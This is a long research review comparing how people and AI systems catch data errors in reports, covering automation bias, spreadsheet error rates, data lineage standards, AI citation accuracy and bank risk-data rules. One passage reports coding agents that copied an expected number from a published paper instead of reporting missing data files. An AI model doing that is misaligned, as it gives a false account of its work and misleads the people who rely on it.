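Beck and colleagues then tested ways of making people more careful. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's. The extra work mostly made them more reluctant to reject values, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Their average accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

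Someone checking a staffing report may suspect that a total is three years old without knowing the current one. If the review form requires a corrected figure with every objection, that person may well say nothing. A box for "doubtful, reason unknown" would be easier to use and would probably collect more warnings, including more false ones.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect. The bonus was only £0.75, so a larger one might have worked, but the researchers also suspect that people were already trying hard and found the task difficult. Starting with three correct or three wrong values made no real difference either. Participants spent about as long on wrong values as on correct ones, averaging 54 and 55 seconds respectively.

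This experiment can't show whether people would have checked a colleague's figures more carefully, because everyone in it believed the values came from an AI. The difficulty of the task may also explain the missed errors as much as automation bias does.

### Distrust and experience

People often distrust AI too much. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a person's. Medical Economics reports that about 75 percent of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial of 50 physicians that may be an example. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial didn't test why access helped so little, but the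 physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions.

Distrust of AI can also make readers doubt correct information. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI label made news headlines seem less accurate, even when they were true or a human had written them. Trusting a whole report a little less doesn't involve checking any of it, and doesn't help readers tell the outdated headcount from the sound budget.

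An AI label may not make readers trust a text less. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people read news, health articles, travel descriptions or jokes that humans had written. The researchers randomly labelled each text as the work of a human, a human with AI assistance, or an AI. The AI labels made people slightly less satisfied and lowered their opinion of the creator's qualifications, but did not change how trustworthy they found the text. A note at the front of a staffing report saying that AI helped to write it might therefore lower readers' opinion of the consultant without making them check the numbers.

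Among participants in the emissions experiment who had answered a survey about AI, the half who were more sceptical of it were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct values. This is a correlation, but it held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. An organisation could reasonably prefer a reviewer who is sceptical of AI when choosing someone to check an AI-written report.

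The Greek teachers complicate this advice. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that teachers rated the AI as less fair, competent and accountable than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh. Sceptical people may check better than enthusiasts on average, even if a group that is sceptical on average still defers in a particular situation. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which warnings about AI's mistakes lowered people's trust in the system but not their reliance on particular misleading articles.

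Experience seems to help protect radiologists from being misled by AI, but not enough to rely on. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which researchers manipulated the AI's output and measured how often it led radiologists to a biased decision. Junior readers made biased decisions in 41.7 percent of cases, and in 20 percent when the AI also displayed a heatmap of the areas behind its answer. Senior radiologists were less vulnerable, but even with heatmaps they made a biased decision in about one case in six. In an earlier mammogram experiment, wrong AI advice worsened the performance of radiologists at every level of expertise (Imaging Technology News, 2023).

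In Atlassian's experiment, by contrast, polish barely affected how well managers spotted the missing section. They were probably familiar with proposals that fail because nobody uses the new system, so they knew what to look for. A radiologist with 14 years' experience also knows what to look for, but a faint cancer is much harder to see than a missing section. Experience may therefore protect people best when they have met the flaw before and can see enough in the document to recognise it. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

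### Correct copies of wrong records

None of these experiments tested a source defect. The researchers left the underlying material intact and put the error somewhere else.

| Task | Where the error was | What people could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing an IT proposal | The plan | The draft itself |
| Reading mammograms | The AI's marks, or their absence | The images |
| Grading an exercise | The suggested grade | A list of right and wrong answers |
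| Diagnosing written cases | The recommended diagnosis | The case notes and medical references |
| Checking emissions | The AI's value | The company's table |

In all of these tasks, readers could find the error by checking the original material. With a source defect, the original material is itself wrong, and checking against it can make matters worse. Suppose a company had left a factory out of its emissions table and the AI had copied the total exactly. The participants were told to compare the value with the table, so the most careful of them would have marked it correct.

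Checking every figure in an AI-written report against the spreadsheet behind it catches fabrications and copying errors, but not errors in the spreadsheet itself. If the payroll still lists someone who left in March, that entry will match. A reviewer who finds that all 200 figures match has good evidence that the model copied the payroll faithfully, but may also become more confident that the payroll is right, which the check gives no evidence for.

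The experiments probably overstate how well readers would catch stale figures in practice. People who had the right cell on the same screen still missed about 23 percent of values taken from the wrong cell. A councillor who reads "330 more staff than it should have" has no table of current staff to check it against, and often no date for the figure.

But some readers have evidence of their own. The head of a parks department who knows that 12 people work there will notice if a report lists 15, however well it reads and whoever wrote it. None of the experiments gave participants this kind of local knowledge. Such knowledge only helps if the report shows figures for each department, because nobody can check a team of 12 against a single total for the whole council.

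## Whether human analysis exposes data problems better

The head of a parks department can spot a wrong headcount in a report by drawing on knowledge from outside it. An analyst who builds a report by hand may gain similar knowledge by running into gaps and contradictions in the records. People who worry that AI hides bad data assume that human analysts notice more of these problems, or at least leave readers more signs of them. Studies of people at work provide some evidence that analysts notice problems, but less evidence that readers hear about them.

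### What analysts notice and what they pass on

For *Untidy Data*, Bartram, Correll and Tory (2021) interviewed 12 people who use data in their jobs but are not professional analysts, and watched them work through their own spreadsheets. Several had marked doubtful data. One highlighted a whole row if it had a serious problem. Another, at a utility company, left a cell blank when a county had no customers of a certain type, but typed a placeholder if a failed join had left the cell empty. A public health officer knew that two reports from one facility in the same month meant a mistake, because facilities don't report that way.

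Those marks often stayed in the working spreadsheet. An analyst at a non-profit marked problems in the data by putting dashes in cells that would otherwise be blank, but the analyst's executives wanted totals for whole portfolios, which don't show the dashes. A fundraiser sent a supervisor "just a clean subset". A director of operations saw no need to document the spreadsheet, because nobody else edited it. In terms of the formula, working by hand may raise *n*, the chance of noticing a defect, while *r*, the chance of reporting it, depends on what the manager wants to see. Bartram and colleagues warn against generalising from so few people.

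Journalists seem more willing to act on their doubts. For *Dirty Data in the Newsroom*, Kasica, Berret and Munzner (2023) interviewed 36 data journalists, 15 of whom had abandoned a project over problems such as messy or unreliable data. One dropped a story about rural internet access because the official figures gave hypothetical rather than actual coverage. Another discovered that two apparent duplicates in a table were a father and son who shared a name and address. Journalists who weren't sure their data were complete might write "at least" before a number.

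A journalist who drops a story over bad data doesn't tell readers about the defect, but doesn't mislead them either. A consultant with a contract to deliver a staffing review can't easily drop the work. Journalists also have legal reasons to be careful about what they print, so they may be a poor guide to how an ordinary office treats its payroll data.

Even people who spend years on a dataset can miss serious defects in it. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people building AI systems for uses such as cancer detection and wildlife conservation. They found that 92 percent of them had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data causes growing trouble later. Some cascades took two or three years to appear. When the cause was poor documentation, practitioners mostly discovered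 the problem by chance while looking through individual records.

A team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Wildlife patrollers told the team that the predicted locations were wrong, which led to the discovery that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. The developers had worked closely with the records, but exposing the gap required people who knew the area.

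The 92 percent is not an error rate for offices, because Sambasivan and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and their participants were building predictive models, not writing reports. Participants could also describe only the cascades they had eventually discovered, so the interviews don't measure how many defects went unnoticed.

### How often people miss errors in spreadsheets

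Research on spreadsheets predates language models and gives a less favourable view of human work. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that seven audits of real organisations' spreadsheets found errors in 24 percent of 367 files. The most recent of those audits generally used better methods and found errors in at least 86 percent of files, so weak auditing probably explains the lower figure.

Estimates of the share of spreadsheet cells with errors vary. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) gives an average of 3.9 percent across studies. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) describes a study that found errors in 1.79 percent of about 271,000 formulas in 50 working spreadsheets from organisations including a bank and a college.

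Even a low rate can matter, because many formulas may feed a single total. If each formula has a chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* formulas is wrong is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

With *e* = 0.0179 and 100 formulas, the chance of at least one error is about 84 percent. But errors are not independent, because copying a formula also copies its mistakes. In the study of 50 spreadsheets, each mistake affected about ten cells on average. If mistakes are a tenth as common but come in blocks of ten, the chance for 100 formulas could be as low as 16 percent, and it would take about 1,000 formulas to raise it above 80 percent.

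The analyst introduces most of these errors, but they become source defects when someone else uses the spreadsheet as data for a report.

People are also much worse at finding such errors than at avoiding them. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, cite research showing that people enter 95 to 98 percent of cells correctly but are only 50 to 80 percent successful when they check whether a cell is wrong. The worked example assumed that a human analyst notices half of all material defects. That is the bottom of the range, but it may still be too high, because an analyst who is busy writing a report isn't usually looking for errors. Aurigemma and Panko also found two commercial checking tools of the time almost useless for flagging mistakes that people had really made.

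Polished reports existed before language models. The fundraiser's clean subset predates ChatGPT, and the auditors who found errors in DOGE's neat savings figures did not attribute any of those errors to AI.

### A trial of human and AI error-checking

The best direct comparison of people and AI at finding errors is a randomised trial by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team got a published social science study with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors and suggest further tests of the findings. The organisers already knew of errors in some of the studies but had not made them public.

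Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the article, data or code themselves. The main models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
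| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors (those that could, in theory, affect the study's claims) as the AI-assisted teams. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, but it could easily explain the differences in minor errors.

Brodeur and colleagues also sorted the errors by where they occurred. This table shows how many more or fewer errors each kind of AI team found than human-only teams did, after adjusting for differences such as the members' seniority.

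| Where the error was | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| Running the regression analysis | −0.60 | −0.89 |
| Copying or reporting the results | −0.34 | −0.65 |

Only the last two figures for AI-led teams are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Of the three types of error, those made in preparing the data, such as merging two files incorrectly, are the closest to source defects, and AI-assisted teams did as well as human-only teams at finding them. But the margin of error for that comparison is about half an error per team in either direction, and the average team found only 0.79 of these errors, so the trial could have missed a large difference.

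On average, teams missed 85 percent of the known errors. The adjusted differences imply that human-only teams missed roughly 78 percent, AI-assisted teams 82 percent and AI-led teams 93 percent. The human-only teams might have found more if they had been given more than a day or rewarded for doing well. Every participant was offered co-authorship regardless of their team's performance.

It isn't clear why teams with access to ChatGPT found fewer major errors. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some teams may have shifted responsibility to the AI. However, among the AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT more tended to find more errors. That difference could be due to chance, but we would expect the opposite if teams were simply relying too much on the AI.

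### How far the trial applies to newer models

The 37 percent reproduction rate is out of date. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents, which can run and debug programs, on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, completed 93.4 percent correctly without human help. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 62.1 percent correctly. The papers were different from those in the trial, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is too large for easier papers alone to explain. Stronger models have come out since.

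The trial's result on major errors is harder to update, because Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether agents could reproduce results, not whether they could find mistakes in them. An agent can reproduce a result by running faulty code correctly and getting the same wrong number as the original researchers.

They did find that a finished paper can stop an agent from reporting a gap in the data. In ten of the tasks, the files needed to reproduce the result were missing, and the correct response was to report that. Claude Code did so every time when it had only the data and code, but only 63.3 percent of the time when it also had the published paper. Codex's score fell from 100 to 90 percent. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not calculate it. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the same files were missing in both versions, so the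 paper is the likely cause.

### Why redoing an analysis finds what reading misses

*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many defects a checker misses when it reads a finished analysis. The VADE system uses AI models to write difficult questions about finance, law and other fields from public documents, along with reference answers. One model builds the reference analysis. A second gets the same evidence and objective and works out its own answer without seeing the first. A third compares the two.

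This comparison had exposed 133 defects in finance and law analyses. Chen and colleagues then gave the uncorrected versions to an inspector that could see both the analysis and the evidence, and then to a second inspector that could also see the first one's report. Together the inspectors found 57 percent of the defects. For another 11 percent, they flagged the right item but misidentified the problem, and they missed the remaining 32 percent entirely. Of the 42 missed defects, 29 had required a change to the analysis's main conclusion.

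The inspectors were models, not people. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model behind the rest of the system, so the gap does not come from using a weaker model as the inspector.

The inspectors found most of the numerical errors and missing evidence. They did worst when an analysis was consistent but the same evidence also supported a different answer, missing 16 of 28 such defects. An inspector checks whether each step on the page holds, while someone who starts from the evidence has to choose the steps and may reasonably choose different ones. If the two answers differ, the difference can reveal a choice that was not stated in the finished analysis.

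The Wellington headcount shows how this could work. An inspector who subtracts Deloitte's benchmark from Deloitte's staff total gets an excess of 330 and sees nothing wrong. Someone who counts the staff from the council's file must decide whether to include vacant posts. If that person leaves out 46 of them, as in the earlier reconstruction, the excess is 284, and somebody has to explain the difference.

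The VADE experiment exaggerates the advantage of reproducing the work over inspecting it. It includes only defects that reproduction had already exposed, so reproduction scores 100 percent by design, and any defect that only an inspector would catch is absent. Language models also judged whether the inspectors had found each defect.

Redoing an analysis also can't correct the evidence it starts from. Two people who independently count the same three-year-old payroll will probably get the same outdated total. In a related test, a reproduction confirmed the answer to a banking question even though a document outside the selected evidence supported a different answer.

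If people also find more data problems by redoing an analysis than by reading it, the benefit of rough human work comes from doing the analysis, which a model can do too. When a model writes a report and a person signs it off, the person only reviews the analysis. The organisation could recover some of the benefit by having someone, or a second model, calculate the main figures from the records before seeing the draft.

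### Errors that models found and people missed

Models have caught data problems that human reviewers did not raise. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers of statistical analyses found data loaded in reverse date order, observations that had silently disappeared, and trading data that assumed 365 trading days a year instead of about 252. Such errors can be hard to see in the finished text because the code still runs and produces a plausible result.

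The AI reviewers' advantage seems to come partly from checking things that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for examining the code, and one said that the human reviews of a paper were very good and that the AI had done better only on the code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, describes an agent that tried to redo selected calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. These concerns are not confirmed errors, but people can now check them.

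Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Human reviewers in earlier trials caught a quarter to a third of planted errors or weaknesses, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. These results are not directly comparable, because the papers and errors were different and Litvak did not count false alarms. Still, they give little support to the claim that current models are generally worse than people at spotting errors in a finished paper.

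All seven errors that no system found were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Institutional records can also have omissions, such as the F-35 assets missing from the Pentagon's property systems.

Current models can also match experts at some kinds of inspection. Chen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra review 50 of VADE's finance tasks that two human experts had also reviewed. Both models flagged all five tasks in which the human review had confirmed a problem, but Claude Fable 5.2 also raised nine false alarms and GPT-6 Astra raised seven. The experts sometimes disagreed with each other too. Across 186 tasks, one flagged 14 and the other flagged five, with four in common.

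Models did worse on four published papers in economic theory, each with a known error. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (June 2026) reports that no model found a true error without substantial human guidance, although ChatGPT Pro sometimes produced a correct counterexample or a repaired proof. Newer models may do better.

These successes come from research papers and public documents, which often include more material to check against than an office spreadsheet does. An agent can notice that an analysis dropped 200 rows if the original data are in the same folder, but a payroll file may come with nothing to compare it with.

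### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies shows whether readers learn more about defective data from human reports than from AI ones. The trial by Brodeur and colleagues gave people and AI the same studies, but asked them to find errors, not to write a report for someone else. In Atlassian's experiment, readers judged rough and polished versions of a proposal, but the flaws were in the plan. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compares the methods chosen by 20 human research teams with those chosen in 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex. This comparison could show whether people and models analyse data differently, but not what a reader would learn from the results.

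Researchers could test this directly by giving human analysts and models the same defective payroll and asking each for an ordinary staffing report, without mentioning data quality. Readers who didn't know whether a person or a model wrote the report would then say which conclusions they would act on and what they would check first. The test should also include sound payrolls, so that a report full of needless warnings doesn't look like a success.

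The test should also include reports that a model drafts and a person edits, since many organisations work this way. Some readers of the human reports should also see the analyst's working spreadsheet. If they catch more defects than readers who see only the finished report, the tidying up that people already do before sending a report helps hide defects.

In the worked example, readers learned of a defect 58 percent of the time with a human report and 40.5 percent with an AI one. The experiment would need about 130 readers for each kind of report to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, provided each reader saw a different analyst's work. If several readers shared each report, the experiment would need fewer analysts, but one unusually careful analyst could sway the result.

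## How data lineage can carry warnings into a report

Human analysts and models often leave known data problems out of their reports. One remedy is to attach warnings to the data, so that they reach the report even if the writer forgets them. This requires data lineage, a record of where a figure came from and every step that changed it. If the Wellington staff figures had stayed labelled with their year through every calculation, software could have printed "uses data from 2021 to 2023" beside the 330, whether or not anyone at Deloitte had noticed the problem.

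### Levels of detail

An organisation can record lineage for whole datasets, for columns, for individual rows or for sentences in the finished report.

| Level | What it records | What it might have shown in Wellington |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The files and tables behind a result | Some staff numbers came from old league tables |
| Column | The fields behind a result | The costing ignored hours worked |
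| Row | The individual records behind a result | The headcount included vacant posts |
| Claim | The data and calculation behind a sentence | Which headcount produced the "330" |

More detailed lineage takes more work to record and maintain. Dataset-level lineage would have exposed the old figures, but finding the vacancies would have required tracing individual posts.

### The PROV model

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines a general vocabulary for lineage. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted it that year. The vocabulary has three basic parts. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a report. An activity, such as merging two files, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened.

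In Wellington, the council's staff records, the league tables and Deloitte's report would be entities. Compiling the tables and writing the report would be activities, and the council, the Taxpayers' Union and Deloitte would be agents. A councillor who followed the links back from the report would reach the league tables and know that the report and the tables were not independent sources.

PROV distinguishes using something from deriving a result from it. A model may open ten files but take its total from only one, so a list of every file it opened is a poor account of where its figures came from. PROV can record derivations, but it does not specify how to identify them.

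PROV can also record that one agent acted on behalf of another, in which case the agent being represented keeps some of the responsibility. A firm could use this to record which parts of a document a model drafted and who is responsible for them. Nobody has published such a record for the Wellington report.

### Recording lineage while programs run

PROV is only a vocabulary, so an organisation still needs software to collect the information. OpenLineage is an open standard for collecting it while data-processing programs run. In OpenLineage's *Object Model*, a job is a defined piece of work, such as a script that rebuilds a table every night, and a run is one execution of that job. Programs usually send messages when a run starts and finishes, naming the datasets they read and wrote. Lineage software then joins these messages into a map of how data moved through the organisation.

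The messages can include "facets", optional blocks of extra information, and warnings can be based on two of these. OpenLineage's *Data Quality Metrics Facet* has fields for the number of missing values in each column and the date the dataset last changed. The *Data Quality Assertions Facet* holds the results of tests, such as whether every staff number is unique.

The last-changed date can mislead because it applies to the file, not the facts in it. An organisation also has to keep the date each figure describes.

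Column-level lineage has to cover columns that affect a result without appearing in it. Suppose a query counts all posts whose status is "filled". The count contains no status values, but a vacant post wrongly marked "filled" still raises it. OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet* calls this an indirect link. A system that kept only direct links would lose the connection between the count and the status column.

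Lineage software can also record links that don't exist. OpenLineage originally assumed that everything a job reads feeds everything it writes. *Toward More Precise Lineage*, by Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues, gives the example of a job that reads tables A and B and writes tables C and D. If A feeds only C and B feeds only D, there are two real links, but OpenLineage would record four, and a warning on A would reach D, which never used it. With ten such pairs, it would record 100 links, 90 of them false. The newer format in OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* lets a program name the real sources of each output.

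Real links can be lost when lineage moves between systems. According to Google Cloud's *OpenLineage mapping*, its service does not import a column-level link unless the message includes a field describing the transformation. A link may therefore be missing from the map only because the sending software left out that field.

### Linking a sentence to its evidence

The last link, from the data to a sentence, is harder to trace because a language model does not produce a reliable record of what it used. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes work with journalists who were extracting officers' names from more than 3,500 police use-of-force cases. To check the model's answers, the journalists often had to read documents dozens of pages long.

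A simple way to trace an answer to its source is to ask the model which sentences it used. Lin and colleagues tested this by giving the model only those sentences and asking the original question again. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer 65 percent of the time, GPT-4o 74 percent and Gemini 2 Flash 53 percent. These are old models, and newer ones may do better.

Their method, BLIP, searches for a short passage that reproduces the answer and stops when removing any more sentences would change that answer. Removing sentences one at a time from the full text cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question. BLIP uses quicker search strategies, and its cost is comparable to that of the original question.

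A passage that reproduces an answer can still be wrong, or the model may misread it the same way both times. The method also works better when the answer is a name than when it is a total. Leaving any patient out of a waiting list changes the total, so the shortest passage that reproduces the total is the whole list.

The useful evidence for a total is the calculation behind it. Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, recommends that banks use the model to write the text and ordinary code to do the arithmetic, so that a reviewer can rerun the code. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) describes a tool that builds a lineage graph from data-analysis code and can check a model's suggestions against the graph.

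### Passing warnings through a calculation

If every figure comes from code, software can pass warnings along with the numbers. A simple version has four steps:

1. **Label the sources.** Each record gets an identifier, the name of its source file and any warnings, such as "old" or "undated". An automatic check can add some of these, as Besanson's metadata check did for stale prices.
2. **Pass the labels on.** When the software copies or filters a record, its labels stay with it. When it joins two records, each value keeps the labels of the record it came from. If a flagged value decided which records to join or keep, the result gets that label too.
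3. **Measure the dependence.** For a count or a total, the software adds up the part that comes from flagged records and divides it by the whole. A record with two warnings counts once.
4. **Attach the warning.** The software gives the model the figure together with a ready-made warning. When the draft is finished, it checks that the warning appears wherever the figure does, and restores it if the model has dropped it.

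The fourth step matters because models sometimes include a warning about a figure in one part of a report and then repeat the figure in the summary without the warning.

Take an invented hospital whose waiting list combines three files.

| Source | Patients | Share of the list | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited file | 12,400 | 53.0% | None |
| 18-month-old file | 8,100 | 34.6% | Old |
| File with missing dates | 2,900 | 12.4% | Undated |
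| Total | 23,400 | 100% | |

The flagged share is

(8,100 + 2,900) / 23,400 = 0.47

so 47 percent of the list rests on flagged data. The finished sentence might read: "The waiting list has 23,400 patients, but 8,100 of them come from an 18-month-old file and 2,900 from a file with missing dates."

This does not mean that 47 percent of the entries are wrong. Some patients in the old file will have been treated since, which makes the total too high. Others will have joined the queue since and be missing from the file, which makes it too low. The hospital can't tell from the labels which effect is larger, but it can tell which records to check. If staff called a random sample of the 8,100 and found that 30 percent were no longer waiting, the estimated total would fall by 2,430, to 20,970, before adding any newcomers.

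A simpler rule is to label every result by its worst input. A total with a single undated patient would then get the same warning as one that is 47 percent flagged. The warnings would also multiply. If one source in ten has a problem, independently of the others, the chance that a figure with *k* sources gets a warning is

1 − 0.9^*k*

This is 65 percent for a figure with ten sources and 88 percent for one with twenty. A report contains many figures, so almost every report would soon have a warning, and readers would learn to skip the warnings. The false links described above would make this worse.

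The flagged share can fall when a calculation drops flagged records, even though the data are no better. Suppose the hospital wants the average waiting time and the 2,900 undated patients have no start date. The software has to leave them out, so the average covers only 20,500 patients and the flagged share falls from 47 to 40 percent. The warning should therefore also count the dropped records.

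Flagged records can also undermine a conclusion about a difference, as they did with the Wellington excess. Suppose last year's list was correct at 23,000, and the hospital reports that the queue has grown by 400. If 4 percent of the 11,000 flagged entries are out of date, that is 440 patients, enough to erase the growth. A hospital that showed warnings only when the flagged share exceeded a fixed threshold, such as 5 percent, could miss a smaller group of records that changed a conclusion. When a conclusion depends on a difference, the hospital should recalculate the result with plausible changes to the flagged records and check whether the conclusion still holds.

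### How often AI citations support their claims

There is much more evidence on citations in AI-written reports than on warnings that travel with data. Most of it comes from research systems that search the web and write reports with links to their sources.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested public AI systems on 303 questions in August 2025. It measured how many citations pointed to a source that supported the claim, and how many relevant statements had no support in any listed source.

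| System | Citations that support the claim | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

A system's citations can be fairly accurate even when most of its statements are unsupported, because citation accuracy is measured only on statements that have a citation. A reader who checked ten of YouChat's links and found that seven supported their statements could easily overestimate how much of the rest of the answer is supported.

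These figures are rough. A language model judged whether each source supported each statement, and its judgments agreed only moderately with people's. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3 percent in one place and 50.3 percent in another.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other benchmarks with different results. On the first, from 2025, citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. On the second, from 2026, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. The benchmarks used different tasks and scoring, so the lower score in 2026 is not evidence that citations got worse.

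Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined where citations go wrong in three open-source systems. In these systems, several agents pass text to one another before a final agent, the orchestrator, assembles the report. The mistakes included missing or incomplete citations as well as unsupported claims. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in about 1 to 15 percent of the sentences sampled. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised several documents at once made mistakes in 62 percent of sampled sentences, and the agent that turned those summaries into notes made them in 71 percent.

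About 85 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator, and more than two thirds of those were citation mistakes. The system often had evidence for a claim but lost the link to it. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it extracts from the original sources instead of another agent's notes. As a result, the share of claims supported by their citations rose about 5 percentage points. This modest gain suggests that an organisation should use ordinary software to carry labels from step to step instead of asking a model to copy them.

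All these tests ask whether a source supports a claim, so an accurate citation of Wellington's outdated league tables would have passed.

### Bank data rules since 2013

Large banks have been working on lineage for more than a decade. In January 2013, after the financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published BCBS 239, a set of principles for collecting and reporting data on risk. Kutler (2026) explains in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* that 11 of the 14 principles apply to banks, which had three years to comply.

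The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), which has the latest published count, found that two of the 31 banks assessed complied fully with every principle as of June 2022. The number was one in the committee's March 2017 report, according to A-Team Insight's *BCBS says bank compliance with risk aggregation principles is unsatisfactory*, and zero at the end of 2018, according to the committee's previous progress report. Kutler notes that the average rating, on a scale of 1 to 4, rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. The committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) gives no new count but describes lineage as a continuing challenge.

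Two out of 31 makes the banks look worse than they are, because a bank that falls short on even one principle doesn't count as fully compliant. If a bank had an 80 percent chance of complying fully with each of the 11 principles, independently of the others, its chance of complying with all 11 would be under 9 percent. Most ratings were "largely" or "fully" compliant. The principles also cover much more than lineage, including governance and the speed of reporting, and some countries never made them compulsory.

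The 2023 report blames old and fragmented computer systems, manual work, underfunded projects and boards that paid too little attention. Several banks still lacked complete lineage, which made it harder for them to find data defects. The 2026 newsletter adds that lineage keeps changing, takes a lot of work to maintain and is hard to buy as a finished product.

Supervisors mostly enforced the requirements by sending letters or ordering independent reviews, and very rarely limited a bank's business or payouts to shareholders. Some banks considered themselves fully compliant while running multi-year projects to fix widespread data problems, so an organisation's own statement that its data are traceable deserves some suspicion.

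In *Understanding, interpreting and opportunities in implementing the RDARR Guide* (2026), the Association of German Banks, which represents Germany's private banks, responds to the European Central Bank's guidance on the principles. It says that tracing every data field is expensive and can bury the useful information, and it would rather trace important data closely and document the rest more simply. A hospital, for example, could reasonably trace its waiting list in detail and its stationery budget hardly at all. The association is lobbying for lighter requirements, but its concern about overload is fair, and labelling everything by its worst input would also bury the useful information.

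The banks also want lineage to begin when data enter a controlled system, and to cover earlier steps only where the risk justifies it. This limit is harder to accept for reports on staff or patients, because many source defects arise when someone first types in the data.

Banks' experience suggests that progress will be slow elsewhere. A city council has far fewer systems than a global bank, but it also has much less money and may have no supervisor asking for lineage. The compliance counts can't show how much traceability improved anyone's decisions, because there is no comparison group of similar banks without the principles.

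### What lineage leaves out

Data lineage shows where a number came from, not whether it is true. If payroll still lists an employee who left in March, the trail from that entry to the reported headcount can be complete and accurate even though the headcount is wrong.

Data lineage usually goes back only as far as the point where a person typed something in. If a clerk misreads a referral letter and enters the wrong date, the lineage begins with the wrong date. Keeping a scan of the letter would let a checker go one step further back, but there may be no document behind a number that someone gave over the phone. Lineage can also stop at old systems, which may export a number with no room for a label. Adding labels to systems as old as some of the Pentagon's could mean rebuilding the software.

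Records that nobody entered, such as those for the Pentagon's missing F-35 assets, have no lineage, so they don't count toward the flagged share. Software should distinguish records that someone has checked from records with no known problem. In the hospital example, the 12,400 unflagged entries came from an audited file, but in most offices a record has no warning because nobody has checked it.

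Readers may take a link as proof. YouChat's deep research answers listed an average of 57 sources but left two thirds of them uncited. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues warn that unused sources create a false impression of validation. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), researchers have rarely studied how experts use information about sources in their work. A link that shows the source's date and any warnings beside the figure would probably help more than a footnote number, because most readers will never open the file.

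## Which statements of uncertainty readers use

Warnings that software adds beside doubtful figures help only if readers notice and understand them. Researchers have tested many ways of expressing doubt, mostly with official statistics, medical evidence and intelligence reports. Expressing doubt as a number beside the claim has generally worked better than using vague words, although readers are poor at judging how much a given amount of doubt should matter.

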